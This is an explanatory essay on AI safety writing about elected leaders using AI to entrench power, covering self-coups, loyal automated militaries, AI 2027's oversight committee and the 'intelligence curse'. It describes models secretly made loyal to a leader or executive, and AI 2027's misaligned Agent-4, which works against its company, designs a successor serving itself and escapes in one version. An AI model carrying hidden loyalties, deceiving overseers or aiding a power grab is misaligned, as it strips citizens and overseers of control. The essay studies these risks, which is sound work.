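# How AI safety writers see the risk that democratic leaders use AI to entrench themselves

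## How could AI free an elected leader from needing other people's cooperation?

Constitutional limits on a president or prime minister hold partly because leaders need other people to carry out their decisions, and those people can refuse. Soldiers can stay in their barracks, police officers can refuse to arrest a judge, and officials can refuse to falsify a vote count. If the count is honest, voters can choose somebody else. This protection fails fairly often, but a leader who wants to ignore a court ruling still needs enough people willing to ignore it too.

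In a self-coup, someone who lawfully holds office unlawfully seizes more power. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in April 1992, when he closed Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's backing. Entrenchment is a broader term for any use of office to make it very difficult for voters, courts or legislatures to remove or restrain the officeholder, and much of it can be legal. Several writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, argue that AI could make both easier, because a leader who could use AI to do the work would need to persuade fewer people.

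Four sources matter most here. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat the danger as one of many that very fast AI progress would bring. AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast from April 2025, depicts a company and the White House jointly in charge of a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "The Intelligence Curse", also from April 2025, is about citizens losing their economic leverage over the state. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote essays in January and June 2026 that include a list of four tools AI could give an autocrat. All of these are arguments and scenarios, and nobody has measured how likely an AI-assisted self-coup is.

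Much of the detail comes from a fifth text, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways one person or a small group could take over a state, even an established democracy. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. Someone inside an AI company, most likely a senior executive, could build hidden loyalties into systems that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few executives or officials could keep exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at strategy, weapons design or hacking. MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper also comes from Forethought, a research nonprofit, so agreement between the two texts should not count as independent support.

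### Armies and offices without people

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with the speed of an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress in which AI does most of the work of improving AI. They estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI research effort overtakes human effort, they expect a century of technological progress in under ten years. Elections and court calendars would not speed up. They suggest that the people running them would feel as if they were living through all the inventions since 1925 while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

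Some AI safety writers worry that "loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies" could free an elected leader from needing other people's cooperation. Citing *The Logic of Political Survival* by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, they point out that even a dictator depends on supporters who administer the state and put down uprisings, and who can desert or overthrow a leader they dislike. The book defines a selectorate of size S, everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and a winning coalition of size W, the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep. When W is large, as in a democracy, paying off each supporter costs too much, so the leader does better by providing things everyone can use, such as roads and honest courts. A leader with a small winning coalition can afford private rewards. When W is small relative to S, supporters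 have a reason to stay loyal, because a defector has only about a W/S chance of a place in the next leader's coalition.

MacAskill and Moorhouse rely only on the theory's starting point, that a ruler needs a coalition. If AI could perform the key functions of the state and followed the ruler's commands, the ruler would no longer need one. Drones and robots would suppress an uprising without anyone having to pay or convince them. Solving alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, would not prevent this, since the danger comes from systems that do exactly what the ruler wants.

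This part of the argument is about dictators, and applying it to an elected leader takes some care. A democratic leader's coalition consists of voters, and robots can't replace them because robots don't vote. But automation does help a leader who has lost an election or a court case and intends to ignore the result. That leader needs police, soldiers and officials to act as though the loss had not happened. If obedient machines do those jobs instead, the leader can go from needing a coalition of millions to needing a very small one.

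MacAskill and Moorhouse name people "already in political power" among those who might seize an AI-controlled military, alongside foreign enemies and the staff of the firms that build it. The methods they list include political subversion, planted instructions, backdoors and cyber-attack. But they mention the self-coup only briefly. Davidson and colleagues give a fuller example in the Forethought report on coups. They imagine a popular president who orders AI systems for the whole executive branch, which carries out the law and commands the military and police. The president demands that the systems put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts, under pressure, allow the plan to go ahead.

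In one report's fullest example of an executive coup, a head of state gains sole access to an AI workforce that is superhuman at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. The scenario involves no robot soldiers. The governing party wins landslides, and the leader sues opponents selectively, stages a cyber-attack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. Much of this assumes that persuasion will work far better than it does now. The report also makes a more mundane point, which seems easier to believe. Governments hold many legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them against chosen targets.

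[Correction: the last sentence above contains a slip. It should read: "A duller point in the same report is easier to believe: governments hold many legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them against chosen targets."]

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would also help a usurper stay in power. They call it lock-in when a regime or set of values becomes so firmly fixed that later generations cannot easily change it. AI can search vast amounts of surveillance data for dissenters, and reliable lie detection would help identify them, though the two writers concede that the same tools could expose people plotting a coup. AI could also offer a more novel advantage, lasting loyalty. Human supporters quarrel, change their minds and die, but a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep restocking its AI workforce with copies, much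 as exact copying of scriptures and constitutions has helped religions and states to last. The comparison is imperfect, because a frozen model would fall behind rival states' systems and the regime would have to check loyalty again after each upgrade.

### Ten officers, or two

A hypothetical example, not taken from the AI safety writers, illustrates how much human refusal can limit a leader. If an unlawful order needs ten officers to comply, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten comply is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If machines that always obey replace eight of the officers, the order needs only the remaining two to comply, and its chance of success rises to 64%.

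Officers do not decide independently, because they watch one another and each one's best move depends on what the others seem likely to do. If the ten always comply together or refuse together, the order succeeds 80% of the time whether there are ten of them or two, and automating eight posts gains the leader nothing. Leaders can also replace an officer who refuses, or may need far fewer people than the organisation chart implies. Hadshar mentions in *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. According to the account Hadshar cites, such small forces win by keeping everyone else from coordinating against them.

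Machines would decide whether to obey less independently than people do. A thousand robots running the same model would make roughly one decision, which would depend on how their developers trained them. This is dangerous if the training favours the leader, but a model firmly disposed to refuse unlawful orders could refuse them everywhere at once.

### Why the problem might come early

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that people hungry for power could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country, well before superintelligence. The paper says this danger probably arrives sooner than a takeover by AI systems themselves, because AI that assists willing and already powerful humans has an easier task than AI acting alone. It therefore rejects the view that these problems can wait because a misaligned superintelligence would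 take over and make them irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them. After a human takeover, nobody could ask an aligned superintelligence to restore the balance of power, since it would belong to whoever had seized control.

That last step is the strongest part of the argument. The claim about order is weaker. A president does start with an army, a budget and legal authority, and a rogue AI starts with none of them. But this only compares how hard the two takeovers would be, and we can infer little from it about how often anyone would try. A failed self-coup can end in prison. Loyal machines are also useless to a president until ministries and armed forces have adopted them, which may happen long after the technology exists. Hadshar adds that people who suspect AI of being misaligned have less reason to rely on it for a power grab. Davidson and colleagues raise the grimmer possibility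 that a usurper takes power with the help of AI that only seemed aligned, then loses power to it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue for acting early because people do not yet know who will come out ahead. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "veil of ignorance", which describes choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them. Before either the United States or China has superintelligence, for example, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Either would choose the guarantee if each extra share mattered less to it than the one before. If value rises with the square root of the share, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Once one side has won everything, it no longer has this reason to share.

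Some AI safety writers argue that nearly everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, but that as it becomes clearer who could gain, those people will work to keep the opportunity open. A sitting president already knows who commands the army, but not who will hold the office when AI becomes capable enough to matter. A party that expects to lose some elections therefore has good reason to limit the winner's power, though that reason weakens as the time approaches. Delay also leaves less time to negotiate new institutions and treaties, which takes years. And because officials serve terms of several years, today's appointments and elections may settle who is in charge at the critical time.

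### The Constitution or the President

If an AI system is going to refuse some orders, someone has to write down which ones in its model specification, a written statement of how the model should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to work out in advance what the specification should require in rare, high-stakes situations. In their example, a system is instructed both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the President's orders, and the President orders something that might be unconstitutional. Developers would have to decide how confident the system must be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

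They leave open when an AI system should refuse an order that might be unlawful. The question is hard because, on a standard cost-benefit view, the answer depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. If wrongly obeying does nine times as much harm as wrongly refusing, the system should refuse whenever it puts the chance of a violation above 10%, and it will then refuse many of the President's lawful orders. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should obey whenever the order is more likely lawful than not, and a President trying to usurp power may get quite far by having clever lawyers make unlawful orders look lawful.

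A military could also leave unclear whether its AI should put the law or the head of state first. In one Forethought scenario, a military under threat hurriedly deploys robots trained to follow both, without guidance on which takes priority, and in some circumstances they carry out illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues give reasons to expect such vagueness. A machine may lack the facts to judge whether an order is legal, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about the law. Commanders may not want weapons that second-guess them. Military AI in 2025 followed instructions, while human operators were responsible for legality.

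MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that AI might refuse to help with intensely power-seeking actions even when they are legal. This would cover legal forms of entrenchment, which an AI that only followed the law would assist. It would also make the AI, and the company that trained it, a judge of ordinary politics, where politicians routinely seek power. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, MacAskill put constitutional crises and attempted power grabs first among the rare situations in which an AI's character matters most. He also complained that a handful of AI companies currently decide that character. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes one remedy, an independent organisation that would stress-test AI systems and hold developers to their own specifications.

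### Would everyone else not stop it?

Almost everybody, including most people who are powerful now, stands to lose if a few people end up making all the important decisions. Legislators, judges, generals, rival parties and rich companies would have reason to resist. Hadshar takes this objection seriously and grants that existing institutions might be enough to prevent this. Democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship, and mature ones almost never have coups.

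Some AI safety writers argue that people who share an interest in resisting a leader may still fail to act on it. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Leaders and companies can hide what their systems do, and citizens may rely on AI advisers that favour the firms that built them, by design or by accident. Resistance also needs coordination, since a general who expects the other generals to stand aside has little reason to resist first. Hadshar acknowledges that interference with public understanding is the least studied part of the argument, and that AI may turn out not to be much more persuasive than people are.

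The strength of the reply depends mostly on how quickly AI transforms government. If that takes decades, courts and legislatures have time to notice and adapt, and the objection looks strong. If it takes two or three years, it could all happen within a single electoral term. At any speed, though, the objection has the weakness that it concerns the end state, in which nearly everyone has lost. An elected leader gets there through steps that each have supporters, such as a faster civil service, a stronger army or a defeat for the other party, and people who support an early step may not realize until late that they are among the losers.

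### Possible usurpers, and what to do about them

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not single out elected leaders. The possible usurpers they name include heads of AI companies, insiders at firms that build military systems, foreign states, and a private group that builds a robot army from scratch. In March 2025 they thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not this century and might well begin within a decade. MacAskill has since put "preventing post-AGI autocracy" first in a list of priorities in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work). His reason is that human labour will lose its value, and those who can spend the most on computing power will command more intelligence than anyone else.

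Their proposals mostly try to keep several parties strong enough to refuse to cooperate. They want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and access to the most advanced AI kept open to many parties. They want voters, investors and journalists to favour responsible politicians and company heads. They also suggest that machine-learning researchers organise and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed lines. Like soldiers who refuse orders, these researchers lose most of their leverage once AI can do their work.

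MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove the rules that keep civil servants from using the best AI, so that officials can keep up. But a leader who wanted to do without officials would also need AI throughout the government. The risk depends largely on whether the systems advise civil servants or replace them, and on who can give the systems orders. For the military, the coups report recommends that orders pass through several officials or need joint approval, and that armed forces buy AI systems from more than one supplier, so that no single person controls enough of them to stage a coup.

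The hardest trade-off concerns the number of AI projects. Some people want to merge the leading efforts into one, so that competition does not push developers to neglect safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a merger could raise the risk of a human power grab, because whoever controlled the single project would have no equally strong rival. In the February 2026 interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked MacAskill why Forethought had nevertheless published designs for an international project. MacAskill admitted "a huge tension", but defended the idea as better than a project run by the United States alone. MacAskill said that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during this period, but that five are unlikely all to do so. Each partner would also want the shared AI's constitution to rule out helping with a self-coup in any member country, including the United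 States, MacAskill said. The argument about the five democracies has the same form as the calculation about the ten officers, and also assumes that they would not turn authoritarian together.

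## Who would command a superintelligence built by a company and the White House?

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss power grabs mostly in general terms. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest concrete picture of a president coming to share command of a superintelligence. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published it. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's material to make it more readable. The five writers worked through the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped it and started over many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

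The web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal and says the scenario is not a recommendation. So when the story's president merges companies, or its officials hide something from voters, the project is suggesting that people might plausibly behave this way. But added detail can make a story feel more likely while making it less likely, because each detail could turn out to be wrong.

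### A committee created by contract

AI 2027 imagines a company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. In early 2027 it shows its newest model to the government, partly because the executive branch is basically the only body that could stop it. A cabinet member mentions nationalisation, but the president's advisers from the technology industry warn against it, and he settles for stricter security terms in the company's contract with the Defense Department. Those terms soon require security clearances. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety, and who might later have refused an order, lose their jobs or their access for fear that they might leak.

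In October 2027 someone leaks an internal memo to the New York Times, which argues that Agent-4, OpenBrain's strongest model, is misaligned and working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House worries about the AI and lost jobs, but also about a private company growing too powerful, with aims that may differ from the country's. Without needing a new law, officials amend the contract again to create an Oversight Committee, through which government employees and company executives manage the project together.

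The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but gives up after intense protests from the staff. It's a little puzzling that the protests work, since in the scenario most of the staff could no longer contribute usefully as of June. Perhaps the officials fear more leaks.

The committee then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is two months behind, and the story's two endings follow from its vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, senior officials come to depend on the successor's advice, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. Until near the end, leaders only appear to be in charge. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against, so the outcome depends on two members' votes.

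### Whose orders it follows

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and trains new models whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses time by doing this, so the president protects its lead using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry. The president closes the AI projects of the next five American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The heads of the other companies could sue, but they accept token payments because the deal brings them into the merged project.

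The new models do what people tell them, so it is urgent to decide whose instructions they should follow. OpenBrain's model specification is vague about this, though it seems to put the company's leaders at the top. Some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world, and Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine how they would justify it to themselves. An executive might think that the president will soon demand the AI's personal loyalty, so it is better to act first. The president might think that nobody voted for the chief executive, and that an executive order would restore democratic authority until someone worked out a longer-term solution. The president's justification is more worrying because much of it is true.

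The committee puts itself at the top of the chain of command. By now it consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Its formally approved orders outrank those of any single leader, and only the full committee can approve changes to the specification. The AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future models. Members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the models, so that nobody gets superintelligent help in plotting against the rest.

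These rules protect the committee's members from each other but do very little to protect anyone else from the committee. The members ask whether they need safeguards against their own hunger for power, but mostly avoid answering. The balance between companies and government may also be weaker than it looks. A president can dismiss most senior officials in the executive branch, so the government's members could all vote as the president wants. If the two sides had equal numbers, the president would then need only one friendly company executive for a majority.

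### What a member could do with it

An appendix to AI 2027 describes much the same routes to power as Davidson and colleagues do, from robot armies to loyal AI officials, and adds some details. If the law requires a human in a post, the leader could appoint the most loyal person available and tell them to follow the AI's instructions. The AI might give competitors subtly bad political advice. Elections might continue, with the AI either faking the results or managing public opinion so well that it didn't need to fake them.

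The appendix also identifies a gap in the idea that AI should simply obey the law. Suppose the specification tells a model to follow the chief executive's orders, and the chief executive orders it to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive. According to the appendix, this would probably not be illegal, so a law-abiding model might do it. The successor's training in the law would then offer little protection.

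Nobody in the story tries any of this in 2027. Some of those who could are decent people, and others worry that their allies would back out or that the AI would betray them. The models also reason in readable English, which helps because researchers who can spot an AI's own hidden goals can also spot a loyalty that somebody planted in it. Alignment work therefore gives some protection against human usurpers, but that protection weakens quickly. By February 2028, the best model is no longer fully transparent to people, and they rely on an older model to check it.

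### An election under the committee

The vice president runs for president in 2028, when AI is voters' top issue. OpenBrain's model could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but nobody can consult it in secret because the logs are shared, and the committee's members support different candidates. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because somebody might otherwise blow the whistle.

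AI 2027 describes its 2028 election as mostly fair, but details in the scenario suggest that it is less fair than that. An incumbent can act on good advice about a crisis, while a challenger with the same advice can only make a speech. And in May 2028 the public gets a version of the superhuman AI with secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI, the issue on which the administration is politically weakest. The vice president trails badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins easily in November. A popular treaty with China also helps him, so it is unclear how much the secret instructions matter. When his opponent argues that Congress should control the AI, he replies that Congress would be too slow, and this satisfies most of the public.

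In another appendix, about who rules afterwards, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the committee can't keep this much power while leaving democratic politics mostly alone. People with access to cheap, honest AI would work out who controlled the country and demand that power return to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to give up its power or subvert democracy, and the authors find both plausible. Democracy's best hope is a divided committee, because a dissenting member could alert Congress, which would have real influence as long as no single faction could turn all the AI systems against it. But some members might favor a takeover because they have old crimes that a superintelligent investigator would uncover, and the AI might be able to offer them a bloodless one with very little risk of failure. The authors think the members would most likely have fought this out among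 themselves in 2028, without the public necessarily noticing.

The AI Futures Project labels even this hopeful ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover" in its own summary, though it adds that the committee thankfully uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author writes that successful alignment would by default leave power with a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and members of the executive branch. This group would be too divided to be "crushingly dictatorial", but the co-author still calls its rule "technofeudalism". Avoiding a crushing dictatorship would depend heavily on the members staying divided, and according to the appendix, some of them could purge the others.

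### One project or several

The slowdown ending contains most of the serious case for a single project under government leadership. The merger lets OpenBrain spend months on safety without an American competitor overtaking it. The outside researchers who join give it five times as much alignment expertise. A government can also impose tighter security against theft. And the public has at least voted for one of the people in charge, which would not be true if a chief executive ran the project alone.

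But the merger also makes colleagues of the executives who were best placed to resist the president and might have fought him in court, and no American company is left with comparable AI. This closely matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's warning about merged projects, and Drago and Laine also oppose centralising AI. The merger frightens China too, which now has a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power and considers going to war. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer slowing down to racing, but they don't recommend this course, and they reject many of the other choices in the story.

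In reality several companies are competing for the lead, so a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 gives OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind. Competition makes a difference at first. Because Elaris has a trustworthy model of its own, the president can order the two leading models to test each other, and if he shuts down Agent-4, the country will still have Elaris's model. Congress also does more, passing a law that gives the Department of Energy access to the companies' best models for security tests.

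The competition doesn't last. Elaris takes over NeuroMorph in October 2027, and in November the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. A committee of officials and executives appears again. Having several companies lets the president choose the winner, but the result is still one project under White House supervision. One improvement is that close allies get votes on a few of the most important decisions, including anything that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. But only the highest levels of the American government know about a deal in which the AI systems divide up the resources of space.

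Competition can't explain every difference between the newer story and the earlier one, because in the newer one Agent-4 escapes, alignment is slightly easier, and the government is somewhat more competent.

### Moving dates

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic essay, credits AI 2027 with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. That is some evidence that AI 2027's authors can forecast technology. It is much weaker evidence for their political forecasts, because the leak, the committee and the merger are all set in late 2027, so nobody could check them by December 2026.

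The authors have changed their minds about timing more than once. At publication they considered 2027 the single most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and some colleagues' medians were in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that the explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all.

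Who would be in command depends heavily on when an intelligence explosion happens. In 2027, it would come under the sitting president, before the 2028 election. In 2030, it would come under the winner of that election, and neither party knows who that will be. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that people will agree on limits before they know who stands to gain, but this hope is much weaker if the November forecast is right.

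### A slower route, with more inspectors

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding all this. It is another long scenario, but this one is a recommendation. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly under a verified agreement. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, told Axios' *First look* that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", but Amodei thinks slowing down is untenable.

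The plan tries to get most progress from larger training runs and less from better algorithms, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, while algorithms are information and spread easily. Kokotajlo also wants companies to be open about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This would address one of the worst problems in the OpenBrain story, where officials could give a public AI secret instructions because so few people saw how the company trained it. A defence of the plan quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that transparency requirements help prevent "AI-assisted executive power grabs", and so help some of the participating governments remain democracies.

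Governments would need considerable powers to enforce the agreement described in *Introducing Plan A*. They would track AI chips, move them to licensed sites and admit foreign auditors. The verification appendix in AI 2027 explains how a similar agreement might work. Each country would register its most advanced chips with the other, tamper-resistant devices would report what the chips are doing, and inspectors would check the devices. The January 2026 scenario includes a cruder emergency treaty, which shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and requires surveillance that is "stifling, but bearable".

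A president could abuse powers like these by giving licences to friendly companies or using a service that searches for hidden chips to watch opponents. Foreign auditors would make it harder to hide a military project, but they would work for other governments, which may not care whether an American president obeys American courts. Publishing the research is a better safeguard because it also informs Congress, journalists and the opposition.

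*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's greater openness but objects that the agreement has no decision procedures. *Total research transparency would be nice* treats openness as the main mechanism for deciding on regulation. The objection about procedures seems right, because access to the same research doesn't settle what governments should do when they disagree about it, and in a deadlock whoever controls the licences and inspectors has the advantage. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario never considers the American government simply taking over the AI companies, though the government has strong political motives and the legal means to do so.

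The AI Futures Project worries about company executives at least as much as presidents. In October 2025 it published a post on how the head of an AI company could quietly take over the world. According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, the 2040 scenario has power gathering around the president and a handful of technology executives by the 2028 election. The danger begins when AI takes over most AI research, which could be long before the public sees the best models.

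Besides slowing down, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest giving broad groups access to the same AI advice and allowing the most powerful uses only while many people watch. They also want developers to test military AI extensively to make sure it won't assist a coup. In a genuine constitutional crisis, such systems could either follow their best reading of the law or stay out and leave the matter to human soldiers. Staying out would protect a democracy only if those soldiers were still strong enough to decide the outcome.

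## Could democracy fail without anyone seizing power?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how democracy could fail without anyone planning it. They think governments look after citizens partly because citizens' work pays for the state. If AI did the work instead, elections could continue while voters gradually lost the means to make governments meet their demands. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a small group of officials and executives knowingly takes command of a superintelligence.

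"The Intelligence Curse" takes its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with a lot of oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. Many resource-rich countries are rentier states, which get their revenue mainly from a resource rather than from taxes on their people's work. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace most workers would give governments and large companies everywhere the incentives of a rentier state.

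### From the office to the treasury

Drago and Laine begin their argument inside companies. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that outperforms junior employees and does one employee's work for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. Most firms would start by hiring fewer graduates, since that is easier than firing people. A recession or a bad quarter would then give them an excuse for layoffs, and as the systems improved, the cuts would move up through management until only the top executives were left. At a few firms the board might replace the executives too, though Drago and Laine call this their most speculative step. Regulation, unions and inertia could slow the process.

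Wealth would then count for more. Investors now struggle to turn money into good work, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often attached to their own projects. With AI, investors could buy as many copies of a talented worker as they could pay to run, and people with ability but no money would find it much harder to displace those at the top. Drago and Laine think politics may be one of the careers least affected, because voters will probably want human politicians and politicians make the rules. They can't say whether AI will favour incumbents. AI should make campaigns cheaper, but the richest candidates may have better AI.

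In this argument, as wages fell, governments would collect less tax from workers and more from AI companies and their biggest customers. In 2022, corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. At present, a good school or a reliable court partly pays for itself, because it makes people more productive and the state can tax what they produce. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that this return would vanish. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to fund the schools.

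Drago and Laine acknowledge that cultures and institutions can resist incentives. But they expect incentives to prevail in the long run because states compete, and a government that spent its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that spent it on more AI. One of their historical examples is bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it. Whole infantries later fought with iron, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Changes like that took centuries, so we can't use them to predict whether a democracy would give way to new incentives in ten years or two hundred.

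It is also doubtful that people who stop earning would lose their political influence. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons: they bring in money, and they can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening revolt. AI would remove the financial reason, but citizens of a democracy would still have the vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions.

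The chapter on the social contract in *The Intelligence Curse* replies, in effect, that citizens can vote their leaders out because leaders need them for the economy and the army. Pensioners may be safe only because they live among workers, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Their example is encouraging, but it can't settle the question, because no country has tried democracy with an electorate whose work hardly matters.

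### What a leader would no longer have to fear

Drago and Laine say the incentives would pull states towards "entrenched authoritarianism", but they say little about how an elected leader would get there. One possible route is that the government comes to depend less on workers' taxes. Suppose a leader postpones an election, and a general strike halves what the government collects from workers. If workers' taxes make up 60% of revenue, the government loses 30% of its income and may have to back down. If they make up 10%, it loses 5%, and the leader can probably wait for the strikers to give up.

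A leader in this position would also have fewer people to keep happy. If most government revenue came from a handful of AI companies, the leader would depend heavily on their goodwill and could win it with permits, electricity and government contracts. The leader could also let universities and courts run short of money without losing much revenue. None of this would require a coup, and much of it could be legal.

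A footnote in *The Intelligence Curse* gives a historical example from Russia, where a sudden move to a market economy in the 1990s let a few businessmen acquire much of the country's wealth. They and President Boris Yeltsin came to depend on each other. Vladimir Putin, who succeeded Yeltsin and won an election in 2000, used this concentrated power to entrench himself and eventually stopped depending on the businessmen. Drago and Laine fear that AI could have similar results if it made workers unemployable overnight.

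They are less sure than MacAskill and Moorhouse that loyal automated militaries would make coups easier, because software could limit who can give orders more strictly than custom limits human officers. They don't guess whether this would make up for no longer having soldiers who might refuse orders.

Amodei made the same economic argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if people lose the leverage this gives them. He is worried here about a small group so rich that it controls government policy through its influence. He treats this as separate from the danger of governments using force against their citizens.

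Amodei fears this has already begun. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP at its height. The same share would be about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei was writing. Amodei also notes that AI data centres account for a substantial part of American growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies. He thinks this helps explain why the companies rarely criticise the government and the government opposes regulating them. But workers were still essential to the economy when Musk made his fortune, so its size is evidence of concentrated wealth but not yet of citizens losing their leverage.

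Amodei worries about very rich people who control a president, while Drago and Laine worry about a president who has power over the rich. Russia suggests that the first situation can turn into the second quite quickly. Amodei wants progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, and more philanthropy. He also wants companies to argue about policy without allying themselves with politicians. Taxes and philanthropy would shrink the largest fortunes, but people living on that money would still depend on whoever decided to pay it.

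### What oil did to democracies

No state has yet depended on AI for its revenue, so the evidence has to come from states that depend on oil. Michael Ross's 2001 article *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying heavily on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Ross found at least some support for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and spend freely, which weakens demands for democracy; it pays for larger security forces; and growth based on oil may not move people into the industrial and service jobs that make them more likely to push for democracy. AI revenue could plausibly have all three effects.

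Comparing countries with one another can mislead, however, because countries with oil may differ in other ways. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested a benefit. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in 2014 and concluded that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely, but only since the 1970s. Most published research still reports some political resource curse, but credible studies find no effect, or find one only in certain periods or places.

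In the 1970s, many oil-producing governments took control of the industry from foreign companies, and prices soared. If that is why the curse appeared then, it depends on who gets the money. A government that owned AI companies or taxed them heavily would look like a rentier state. If it let them keep most of their profits, it might have Amodei's problem instead.

*The Intelligence Curse* treats the effect of oil on governance as better established than it is, but it also discusses the exceptions. It cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That finding is reassuring for established democracies and is probably more directly relevant to them than anything else in the essays.

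Norway is the best-known exception. Its fund for investing oil income holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and the country has remained a healthy democracy. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials, working courts and an active press long before it found oil. They doubt that many countries could do as well, and building such institutions quickly would be even harder.

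Norway also shows a problem with the warning sign they propose, which is that a country's sources of revenue begin to look like those of a resource state. By their own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. These shares are almost the same even though the countries are very different, so we can learn little from the share without knowing about the institutions that handle the revenue.

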